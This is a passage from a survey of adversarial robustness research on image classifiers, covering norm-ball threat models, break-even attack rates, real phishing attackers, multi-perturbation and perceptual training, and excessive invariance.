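If a model has clean accuracy c, an attacker needs 1/(1 − c) random images on average to find a mistake. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench gets 6.4% of unaltered images wrong, so the attacker needs about 16 tries. The best ordinary model gets 0.5% wrong, so the attacker needs about 200. On ImageNet, the attacker needs about 5 tries against the most robust model and about 11 against the best ordinary one.

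Robust accuracy already counts mistakes on unmodified images, because the norm ball includes a perturbation of zero. But it is an average over starting images drawn at random, and an attacker who can choose the image needs only one that the model gets wrong. Not every attacker has that choice. For example, a pirate who wants to stream a particular fight can't use a different video.

Gilmer and colleagues found people doing something similar for fun with a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Users fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, presumably without special knowledge of machine learning. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), an essay on their paper, concludes that developers should worry first about a crowd of internet trolls trying silly things, and only later about a sophisticated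 attacker.

### Goodfellow's dissent and the break-even point

The paper's main text suggests that a classifier that makes mistakes in a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow, one of its five authors, disagrees in a subsection of his own. He argues that, for security, the volume of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and whether many models make the same errors. His example is the one-step gradient attack, which computes one altered image from each original. These images take up no volume, but an undefended network misclassifies nearly all of them, and an attacker can produce more at will.

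Goodfellow also thinks researchers should choose between models by estimating the conditions in which they will be used. Assuming that no attacker will ever appear is usually too optimistic, and assuming that every input comes from an attacker is too pessimistic. Suppose that a share q of inputs comes from attackers who keep to the norm ball. Let c and r be a model's clean and robust accuracy, with subscripts R for the robust model and O for the ordinary one. On the attacked inputs the robust model gains q(r_R − r_O), and on the others it loses (1 − q)(c_O − c_R). The gain is larger than the loss when

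$$q\;>\;\frac{c_O-c_R}{(c_O-c_R)+(r_R-r_O)}$$

The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard is 5.9 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model. If the ordinary model fails on every attacked image, the robust one is 75.28 points more accurate on those. The robust model therefore has higher overall accuracy only if more than 5.9/(5.9 + 75.28), or about 7.3%, of images are attacked. The same calculation gives a break-even point of 16.4% for the most robust ImageNet model on the leaderboard and 31.9% for the most robust CIFAR-100 model. For the average robust model in Bunzel's comparison, it gives 18.3% on CIFAR-10 and 27.7% on ImageNet.

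Goodfellow's example, from earlier work with Harini Kannan and Alexey Kurakin, had a break-even point of 7.1% under a ten-step attack. A stronger attack would have lowered the robust model's score and raised the break-even point.

His example also included a third model that was never the best choice, although it was more robust than the undefended model and had better clean accuracy than the most robust one. This can happen when a model gives up too much clean accuracy for too little robustness. Suppose model A scores 80% on clean images and 0% under attack, B scores 70% and 10%, and C scores 68% and 30%. B beats A only if more than half of all inputs are attacks, but C beats B once attacks exceed about 9%, so B is never the best of the three.

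These thresholds treat all mistakes as equally harmful. If a mistake on an attacked image is ten times as harmful as one on an ordinary image, the CIFAR-10 threshold falls from 7.3% to about 0.8%. A bank might reasonably choose a robust model, then, even if attacks are rare. But the calculation assumes that attackers stay inside the norm ball. If they crop or rotate images instead, and the robust model is no better than the ordinary one at classifying those images, no attack rate can justify its lower clean accuracy.

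### Background changes and random lines

Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading MNIST defence of the time outside the norm ball. The defence was a network that Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Many researchers had tried to break it within that limit, and none had succeeded. Gilmer and colleagues instead let the attacker change a picture in any way that left the digit clearly recognisable.

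Their first attack changed only the background pixels, which could take any value. They counted a pixel as part of the digit if it was within two steps, horizontally or vertically, of a pixel brighter than 0.7. The network's accuracy fell to 0%.

In the second attack, the attacker drew a line across the picture at a random angle, then tried another line if the network still gave the right answer. The attacker needed no knowledge of the network or its training data. The network made a mistake after a median of six tries.

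Gilmer and colleagues weren't surprised, since Madry and colleagues had never trained the network for such changes. They also explain that a larger norm ball would not help, because the altered pictures were so far from the originals that a ball wide enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits. The network scored 0% on the background changes, so the training didn't help against them. To tell whether it helped against the random lines, we would need to know how many tries it takes to fool an ordinary network, which Gilmer and colleagues don't report.

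Like Goodfellow in his lecture, they concluded that the best defences essentially optimise the norm-ball score directly and "seem not to generalize to other threat models". In 2018 the evidence for this was still limited. Besides these two attacks, they cited a study in which the same MNIST network failed against small perturbations in other norms. To test this properly, they proposed training models on some content-preserving changes, such as certain distortions, and testing them on others that the developers had held back.

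Modern Descartes compares the research to looking for a lost key only under the streetlight. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post about the paper, suggests that the problem became popular because it fits in one short equation and requires no knowledge of a particular application. In a footnote to the paper, however, Goodfellow defends work on small perturbations as basic research if it reveals something fundamental about deep networks, which may later help with security.

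### What real attackers do

Most of the evidence about real attackers comes from phishing and spam, where criminals try to get past machine-learning filters every day. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system looks for phishing websites. In July 2022, the system was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. The great majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

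This sample may miss very successful gradient attacks. It consists of pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so a page that an attack made it confidently label harmless would not have reached the researchers. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and they call for forensic methods that could detect this.

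Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers often measure an attack's efficiency in queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues found at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none measured human effort.

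Real systems also contain more than a classifier. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones block attacks at scale, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. The later layers combine machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker may get no immediate response. This hinders attackers who use gradients, but also anyone who tries the test set attack or draws random lines.

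In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested detectors that compare a web page with the logos or layouts of known brands. They ran the detectors on 451,000 real phishing pages and inspected 6,000 misses by hand. For the four detectors that rely on logos, visible differences, such as a missing logo, an outdated one, or the brand's name in capitals, accounted for between 35% and 76% of the misses. Some of these differences may not have been attempts at evasion, since a careless criminal may just have copied an old logo.

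In the remaining cases, the logo looked like the real one. One detector, Phishpedia, requires a similarity score of 0.83 to recognise a brand. Of 206 lookalike logos it found on the page but failed to match, 190 scored between 0.6 and 0.83. Ji and colleagues think some attackers may be deliberately keeping their logos' scores just below the threshold. But an imperfect copy could get such a score by accident, so this is weak evidence of adversarial perturbations.

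Ji and colleagues also compared visible changes with small perturbations by placing altered logos on copies of real login pages with misspelt web addresses such as "faceb00k". Phishpedia flagged 67.7% of these pages when the logo was unaltered and 58.3% when PGD had perturbed it. Changing the case of the letters in the logo reduced detection to 35.6%, and removing the logo reduced it to 11.4%. They used the same perturbed logos for every detector, and an attack aimed at Phishpedia might have reduced detection further. Even so, an attacker who could remove the logo would have had little need for a gradient-based attack.

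Visible changes can put off victims, though. In a dissertation on phishing detectors, Yuan found that people were more likely to notice altered phishing pages when the alterations included typing errors. Some attackers therefore have a reason to keep their changes subtle, even if the changes don't need to be invisible.

More recent papers differ on how much the absence of gradients matters. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns systems that watch a network for intruders. Outsiders can't read these systems' gradients, and operators don't intend them to answer outsiders' queries. The systems' input measurements also depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely. The necessity argument is therefore weaker for these systems.

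On the other side, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that attackers who get some feedback from the system could find adversarial examples without gradients, by making random changes, keeping the one that works best and repeating.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that most research on attacks deals with evasion (fooling a finished model), while practitioners worry more about poisoned training data and stolen models. Practitioners' priorities are an uncertain guide, though, because the paper also reports that attacks on machine-learning systems are much more common than many practitioners realise.

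Apruzzese and colleagues argue that criminals use the cheapest method that works. If so, we can infer little from the current lack of gradient attacks about what attackers would do once defenders had blocked the cheaper methods. There is little sign that defenders have blocked them. *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, by Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, studied messages that passed every filter at five companies over ten months and were stopped only when recipients reported them. Many such attacks use cloaking, which hides a malicious page from automated visitors but shows it to the victim.

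OECD's *Over One Million Phishing Emails Evade AI Security via Text Salting* (July 2026) described a campaign found by the security company Barracuda. The attackers used large language models to produce emails in bulk, and added hidden, harmless text to get them past filters, including ones that use AI. The recipient doesn't see the added text, so in one sense the change is imperceptible. But the attackers could add as much as they liked, and because they wrote the emails themselves, they had no original to stay close to.

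## The case for widening the set of perturbations

Unlike the spammers in Barracuda's report, many attackers have to start from a given picture or video. For these attackers, some researchers take a middle position. In terms of the necessity argument, they would keep a precise threat model but enlarge B(x), the set of changes the model trains on, until it fills A(x), the set of everything the attacker can produce. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) call resistance to several kinds of perturbation "an essential step" towards universal robustness.

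### Training on several kinds of change

The most direct way to enlarge the set is to list several kinds of change and train on all of them. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, defined two error rates for a list of sets S₁ to Sₙ, where each set holds the altered versions of x that one kind of attack allows:

$$R_{\max}=\Pr\big[\exists x'\in S_1(x)\cup\dots\cup S_n(x): f(x')\neq y\big],\qquad R_{\mathrm{avg}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Pr\big[\exists x'\in S_i(x): f(x')\neq y\big]$$

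The worst-case error is the error rate when an attacker picks the most damaging kind of change for each image. The average error is the mean of the error rates for each kind. Classifier P in the earlier example has an error of 5% under small pixel changes and 60% under rotation, so its average error is 32.5%, but its worst-case error is 63%. Researchers usually report the union accuracy, which is 100% minus the worst-case error.

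Each error rate has its own training method. In the "max" strategy, the defender runs every attack on each training image and trains on the altered image with the highest loss. In the "avg" strategy, the defender trains on all the altered images. Both strategies need more computation with each added attack.

Tramèr and Boneh tried this on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of about 7.8. (The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes, so changes of +6, −8 and +3 have an L1 norm of 17.) The network trained only on L-infinity changes had 71.0% robust accuracy against them, and the one trained only on L1 changes had 66.2% against those. If training on both norms didn't reduce robustness to either, one network could have reached a union accuracy of 66.2%. The max strategy reached 61.1% and the avg strategy 59.4%. When they combined L-infinity changes with small shifts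 and rotations, the best union accuracy was 65.7%, compared with a possible 71.0%.

The loss of accuracy was much larger on MNIST, where training on L-infinity, L1 and L2 together gave a union accuracy of 52.4% instead of a possible 71.8%. This was partly because the networks learned to ignore any pixel below a certain brightness, which stops small L-infinity changes but also leaves gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks without a useful gradient. The attacks used in training therefore failed, and the networks never learned to resist stronger ones.

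Maini and colleagues thought the max strategy searched badly because each attack explores only its own ball. Their method, multi steepest descent, builds a single perturbation. At every step it tries one move for each norm, projects each result back into that norm's ball, and keeps the one with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, it reached a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for avg and 34.9% for max. The network scored 2.7 points lower on L-infinity attacks than one trained on those alone, but 2.7 points higher on L2 attacks than one trained on L2 alone. Some of the drop in accuracy in earlier experiments may therefore have come from poor training methods.

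Union accuracy is still low. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which sends each image through specialised sub-networks, reports 18.23% union accuracy over the three norms on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.21% for multi steepest descent. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the figures are 39.65% and 35.84%. *S2O* (2026) points out that union accuracy cannot exceed the lowest accuracy on any one norm.

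### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that in some settings no training method can succeed. They considered data with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, which usually equals the class, and many weak features, each very slightly correlated with the class.

Suppose there are 10,000 independent weak features, each with a mean of +0.03 in class +1 and −0.03 in class −1, and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a mean of +300 or −300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 99.9% of the time. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06, which moves the sum by 600 and swaps the two means. The same attacker can't turn a strong feature of +1 into −1. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can, but it can move the sum of the weak features by at most 2.

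A classifier can resist the L-infinity attacker by relying on the strong feature, or the L1 attacker by relying on the weak features, but it can't resist both. If the L1 attacker flips the strong feature in inputs of class +1, and the L-infinity attacker raises every weak feature in inputs of class −1, then in both groups the strong feature is usually −1 and the weak features average +0.03. The two groups are statistically identical, so the classifier can't distinguish them, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same is true with the classes exchanged. The average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than answering +1 every time.

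They proved a similar result for L-infinity changes combined with shifts and rotations, where the attacker hides the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones. The minimum average error approaches 50% as the number of possible positions grows.

Real images are more complicated than this, and Tramèr and Boneh don't claim that the conflict is unavoidable in practice. On CIFAR-10 it reduced robustness by about five points, so networks do learn some features that withstand both attacks. But the theorem means that being able to achieve each kind of robustness alone doesn't guarantee being able to achieve both together.

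### Measuring distance in a network's features

A defender could use one distance that is small whenever two pictures look alike, instead of listing kinds of change. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) wanted to train against every change that people can't notice. Nobody can compute that set, so they approximated it with LPIPS, an existing measure that compares how a neural network responds to two pictures.

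To compute LPIPS, one runs both pictures through an image classifier and records the signals inside it at every layer. One rescales these signals so that no layer or position dominates, and joins them into one long list, φ(x). The distance is the ordinary L2 distance between the two lists:

$$d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$$

Perceptual adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training with this distance in place of the pixel norm. The limit is still a norm ball, but in feature space. Its shape in pixel space is complicated, so an attacker can't get back inside it by clipping each pixel. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack instead subtracts a penalty from the loss whenever the picture exceeds the limit, and adjusts the penalty until the picture is within the limit. For training, they used a faster version that sometimes exceeds the limit. The network that measures the distance can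 be the one being trained or a separate one, such as the older image classifier AlexNet.

An online study tested whether LPIPS matches what people see. Participants viewed about 2,800 pairs of original and altered pictures, one picture after the other for a second each, and said whether the two were the same. The pairs came from seven kinds of attack at three strengths. Across the combinations of attack and strength, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that participants called different.

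The table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The four attacks are L-infinity (8/255), L2 (1.0), a spatial attack that bends the picture slightly, and one that changes its colours. Perceptual training used none of these attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy, four attacks | Accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All four attacks, avg | 86.8 | 14.7 | 1.1 |
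| All four attacks, max | 84.0 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual, using the network's own features | 82.4 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| Perceptual, using AlexNet's features | 71.6 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

The AlexNet version beat networks trained on all four attacks, and perceptual training took a quarter of the time. On ImageNet-100, with attacks on JPEG compression added, the best perceptually trained network classified 32.5% of images correctly under every attack, compared with 12.3% for the best network trained on a single attack and 0.5% for one trained on L-infinity changes.

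Laidlaw and colleagues explain this by comparing how far equally noticeable changes of different kinds move an image. These distances can vary greatly in pixel norms, so a pixel-norm ball would have to be very large to include them all. The distances are similar in LPIPS, so a ball of moderate size can include most of the changes.

But the AlexNet version lost 23 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training. It also scored only 28.7% on L-infinity attacks, while a network trained on those attacks alone scored 49.0%.

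The four attacks may also not have been unforeseen. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, argue that the perceptual attack used in training was stronger than the test attacks and covered a large portion of them. Laidlaw and colleagues' own results support this, since nearly every image vulnerable to L2 or spatial attacks was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. Their experiment is good evidence that one broad ball can replace a list of narrow ones, but weaker evidence that robustness extends beyond the ball. Even inside the ball, the networks were far from robust, as the last column of the table shows. On ImageNet-100, the strongest perceptual attack reduced the best network's accuracy to 2.4%.

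A perfect perceptual distance would also leave out many real attacks. Laidlaw and colleagues exclude visible patches, such as a sticker that makes a classifier misread an object. Unnoticeable changes belong to the most restricted of Gilmer and colleagues' five categories, for which they found no convincing real attacker. To include the pirate's cropped picture or the phisher's missing logo, researchers would need a distance that ignores changes people can see but don't mind.

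### Fooling the distance

Mangal and colleagues had warned that an attacker might fool both the classifier and the network that judges similarity. Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen had already shown in *E-LPIPS* (2019) that LPIPS can rate very different pictures as similar and nearly identical pictures as different. They first took a picture and a slightly noisy copy, and searched for other pictures whose LPIPS distance from the original was no larger than the copy's. They found wildly different pictures, about 16 times as far from the original in the L2 norm as the noisy copy. They then searched for small pixel changes that made the LPIPS distance large. On average, pictures that looked almost identical ended up about three times as far apart in LPIPS as two unrelated pictures from the dataset.

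When very different pictures are close under the norm, the ball can include pictures whose true class has changed, and training then teaches the network wrong labels. The ball also leaves out changes that an attacker could use, because some nearly identical pictures are far apart under the norm.

Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, measured how often such attacks succeed. They used 12,227 cases in which people had unanimously judged which of two distorted pictures was closer to a reference. The AlexNet version of LPIPS gave rankings that matched the human judgement in 11,303 of them. PGD changes of at most about four brightness levels reversed 78% of those matching rankings. For plain L2 distance, which matched the human judgement less often before the attack, the same attack reversed only 24% of the matching rankings.

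The high correlation in Laidlaw and colleagues' study doesn't resolve this objection, because participants saw no pictures made specifically to mislead LPIPS. They saw pictures made to fool classifiers, including some from attacks that searched within the LPIPS limit.

Researchers have tried several repairs. Kettunen and colleagues averaged the distance over random shifts, flips, colour changes and rescalings of both pictures. Even when the attacker knew about the averaging, the distance of the wildly different pictures fell from about 16 times that of the noisy copy to 3 times, and agreement with human judgement stayed about the same. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) builds a distance from a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it comes with a certificate that changing one picture by δ changes its distance from any other picture by at most the L2 norm of δ.

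The most successful repair uses ordinary norm-ball training. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to withstand L-infinity changes of 4/255. They then tested how often its features matched people's choices of which of two pictures was closer to a reference. For one version of CLIP, agreement rose from 85.1% to 91.1% on unaltered pictures and from 0.0% to 71.8% under attack. But on another dataset of such choices, agreement under attack reached only 20.3%.

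They also tested a practical use, detecting sexual or otherwise unsafe images by comparing them with known examples. Uploaders have a reason to evade such a filter. Under L-infinity attacks of 8/255 designed to make unsafe images pass as safe, the repaired model had about 75% accuracy, while the alternatives had less than 40%.

These results support the claim that norm-ball methods are reusable, since the methods improved the distance that was supposed to replace pixel norms. But LipSim's certificate again covers only perturbations within a pixel-norm ball, and Croce and colleagues tested their model only with norm-bounded attacks. A more robust distance also doesn't automatically give a better classifier. *R-LPIPS* (2023) trained a version of LPIPS adversarially but left its use in perceptual training to future work.

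### A bound for attacks nobody listed

Any list of perturbations is incomplete, as is any single norm ball. Tramèr and Boneh showed how easily a list can miss a perturbation by combining just two attacks, both of which their networks had trained on. Their attacker could, for instance, use half the allowed rotation together with half the allowed L-infinity change. This reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

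Dai and colleagues asked when robustness to a known set of changes limits the damage from a larger, unknown one. They call the set used in training the source, S, and the attacker's set the target, T, and they assume that T contains all of S and more. They split the classifier f into a feature extractor h and a final step g that turns features into class scores. Their central quantity, the variation, measures how far apart an attacker can push the features of two altered versions of the same image:

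$$V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big]$$

Let L_S and L_T be the average worst-case losses over the two sets. For each image, compare the worst altered version in T with the worst one in S. Both lie in T, so on average their features differ by at most V(h,T). If σ is a Lipschitz constant for g and ρ is one for the loss, the final step can magnify this difference by at most σ, and the loss by at most ρ. It follows that

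$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

The loss under unknown attacks exceeds the loss under known attacks by at most a fixed multiple of how much the unknown attacks can disturb the features.

The bound is useful only when the variation is small. Suppose h outputs the class scores, so that g changes nothing and σ is 1. Suppose also that the loss is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, for which ρ is at most √2. If the source loss is 1.0 and the variation over T is 0.5, the target loss is at most about 1.7, which is better than the 2.3 from guessing at random among ten classes. If the variation is 2, the bound allows a loss of 3.8, which is worse than guessing. A small variation isn't enough, though, because the bound limits only the increase in the loss. A network that gives every picture the same scores has a variation of zero but is useless as a classifier.

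The defender also can't measure V(h,T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues look for an expansion function s that bounds the target variation using the source variation, so that V(h,T) ≤ s(V(h,S)), and that shrinks to zero as the source variation does. If such a function exists, the defender can lower the bound by reducing the variation over known attacks. They proved that one exists for certain linear feature extractors when S is a norm ball and T also includes a ball in another norm. One generally doesn't exist when S contains only the unaltered image, because the source variation is then always zero, even when the target variation isn't.

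For neural networks, Dai and colleagues could only measure how much the variation grows when the set of perturbations widens. Across 315 snapshots of networks trained on L-infinity changes of 8/255, doubling that limit raised the variation by a factor of at most 1.72. Across 315 snapshots trained on L2 changes of 0.5, adding the L-infinity ball of 8/255 raised it by a factor of up to about 16, which would make the bound very weak. Such measurements require an attack that can already be run. Dai and colleagues concede that their bounds can be loose and may poorly predict losses under unforeseen attacks.

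The theory did suggest a useful training method, though, which adds a penalty on the source variation to adversarial training. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on L-infinity changes, the penalty raised union accuracy over a wider set of attacks from 2.48% to 12.59% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.83% to 72.91%. The penalty worked better with perceptual training, where it raised accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8% and clean accuracy from 71.6% to 72.5%. Union accuracy over the four attacks in the table improved by only one point, to 28.8%.

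### Updating the model as attacks appear

A defender who can't anticipate every attack could instead respond to each new one. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) describe a defender who keeps a growing list of known attacks. The model's worst-case loss over that list must normally stay below a strict limit, but a looser limit applies for a grace period after a new attack appears, while the defender updates the model. The model therefore needs some robustness to attacks it wasn't trained on, and the defender needs a quick way to train it against new attacks without losing robustness to old ones.

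Their method, continual robust training, begins with adversarial training on the first known attack and fine-tunes the model whenever another appears. Fine-tuning was already a common way to make models resist several attacks, according to *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025). But it can make a model lose some of its robustness to earlier attacks. When Dai and colleagues fine-tuned an L2-trained CIFAR-10 network on the spatial attack alone, its accuracy on L2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%.

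To prevent this, they penalised the largest distance an attack could move the class scores from those of the unaltered image. With the penalty in both stages, accuracy on L2 attacks fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%. They justify the penalty with a bound similar to the one from 2022, except that it doesn't require one attack's set of perturbations to contain the other's. Under this bound, the difference between a model's losses on two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the average distances each attack can move the scores, plus a small term for sampling error.

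The table shows results for three versions of the method on CIFAR-10 as the defender learns of four attacks. Two versions fine-tune on one attack at a time and more often choose attacks that the network handles badly. The third runs every known attack on each image and trains on the most damaging one, without the penalty. The percentages are union accuracies over the attacks known at each stage.

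| Newest attack | One attack at a time | One at a time, with penalty | Worst attack per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 (initial training) | 69.7 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| Spatial | 48.1 | 55.8 | 51.3 |
| L-infinity | 29.0 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| Recolouring | 29.4 | 34.9 | 36.0 |
| Total training hours | 15.7 | 26.9 | 26.8 |

By the last stage, the version that trained on the worst attack without the penalty did slightly better in about the same total time. The penalty helped more at the beginning. After training on L2 attacks alone, the network with the penalty had a union accuracy of 31.3% over all four attacks, compared with 1.2% for the network without it. Its later updates were also faster, with the last taking 3.4 hours instead of 8.5. Training from scratch on all four attacks with the max strategy gave 37.4% but took 61 hours. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch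 was better than fine-tuning.

The early advantage depends heavily on which attacks come next. Dai and colleagues also tested networks trained on one norm against twelve attacks, including artificial snow, distorted pixels and kaleidoscope patterns. Union accuracy was at most 1.3% without a penalty. With one, it reached at most 8.4%, in a network trained to keep its scores steady under random noise.

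Continual training therefore depends on learning of attacks quickly and being able to reproduce them. Researchers usually publish the code for a new attack, but criminals don't. The companies in Boulila and colleagues' study learned of successful phishing emails only from their recipients.

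## Whether the norm ball asks for the right behaviour

Adversarial training and certification both give an altered image the label of the original, whether the allowed changes form one norm ball, several, or a ball in feature space. This assumes that no allowed change alters the true class. The argument that norm-ball robustness is necessary relies on the same assumption. If an allowed change turns a 3 into a 5, a model has to call the 5 a 3 to count as robust.

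### Excessive invariance

An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer while the true class stays the same. The opposite error is an invariance-based adversarial example. If f is the model, c(x) the true class and x an image that the model classifies correctly, it is an altered image x′ with

$$f(x')=f(x),\qquad c(x')\neq c(x),\qquad \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon$$

Here the model gives the same answer even though the object has changed. A certificate can't prevent this error, because it proves only that the answer stays the same.

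In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) first showed how much an image can change without changing a network's output when the size of the change is unlimited. They built an ImageNet classifier that they could run backwards. Its last layer holds 1,000 class scores and many other numbers that don't affect the classification. They combined the scores from one photograph with the other numbers from a second, then computed the image that would produce this combination. It looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first.

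"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes excessive invariance to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding features that predict the label but not for using the rest. In one test, a pixel was added to each MNIST digit, and its position indicated the class. A standard network made no mistakes on the training images, but got 73.8% of test digits wrong when the pixel was missing. Ordinary training can therefore cause excessive invariance even when it doesn't involve a norm ball.

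Norm-ball training might make a classifier more likely to miss changes that alter the correct label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a digit classifier that resists small changes by first rounding every pixel to black or white. Suppose someone adds strokes at 49% brightness that turn a 1 into a 4. A person sees a 4, but the rounding erases the strokes and the classifier still outputs 1.

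### Digits that people relabelled

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this on networks that others had published as robust. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, they searched the training set for the most similar digit of another class, after trying small rotations, shifts and changes in size. They then moved the test digit towards that one as far as the limit allowed. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

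The table gives percentages. The last two columns show how often each network agreed with people on the digits that people had relabelled.

| Limit on the change | Digits that people relabelled | Ordinary network agrees with people | Network trained on L-infinity changes of 0.3 agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21 | 33 | 0 |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37 | 51 | 16 |
| L0, about 25 pixels | 55 | 80 | 56 |

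Only the first row lies within the budget the robust network was trained for. The figures for the networks come from a few dozen images each, but the other robust networks the team tested also did worse than the ordinary one in every row.

A member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand. With a limit of 0.4, people relabelled 88% of them. One published network was certified to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on only 12% of the handmade digits and 63% of all 100 automated ones. The proof was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed the original labels, many of which no longer fitted the altered images.

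Tramèr and colleagues then trained networks with L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4. As the budget grew, the networks resisted ordinary attacks better but agreed with people less often on the relabelled digits. Even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training reduced this disagreement, but networks with large budgets still did worse than the undefended one.

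These errors don't show up in ordinary test scores because MNIST digits are so uniform. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and small changes to the image barely affect it. A network can rely on such a clue and score well on the test set, which contains no redrawn digits.

Choosing a better budget can't fully solve this. Suppose the nearest picture of another class is at distance 5 from x, while a harmless change, such as a shift, moves x by 8. A model robust up to 4 may still fail on the shifted picture, but a model robust up to 8 must wrongly give the picture at distance 5 the same label as x. A distance that always put pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes would avoid this problem. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as classifying perfectly, since anyone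 who had it could label each picture by its nearest neighbour. The perceptual distances discussed earlier can therefore reduce the problem but not remove it until classification is solved.

All of this evidence comes from MNIST, with budgets about ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The team chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which anyone had trained networks to resist such large changes. For photographs, they cite an earlier finding that an L-infinity change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a shower-curtain print. That change is four times the usual ImageNet budget, so the finding doesn't settle whether the usual budgets are safe.

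### The plateau near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues found evidence that even 8/255 is too large for some CIFAR-10 images. They had set out to learn whether more computing power could solve the benchmark. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, from generators of varying quality, and fitted formulas to the results. For a hypothetical generator whose images matched real ones perfectly on a standard quality measure, one of their formulas predicts the loss under attack as

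$$L(N,D)=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. They converted loss to accuracy with a second fit, accuracy ≈ 1.258 − 0.750L.

With 300 million parameters and 300 million images, the predicted loss is 0.65 and the predicted accuracy is about 77%. Making both a hundred times larger takes 10,000 times as much computation and raises the predicted accuracy only to about 85%. However large they become, the predicted loss never falls below 0.48, which corresponds to about 90% accuracy. With the best generator the team actually had, the accuracy predicted by the same formulas levels off near 84%.

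They estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips of the time. Their largest run used a little over 10²¹, so the estimate extrapolates by a factor of hundreds of millions, and it assumes that training methods stay the same. It is better evidence that scaling alone is impractical than that 90% is a true ceiling.

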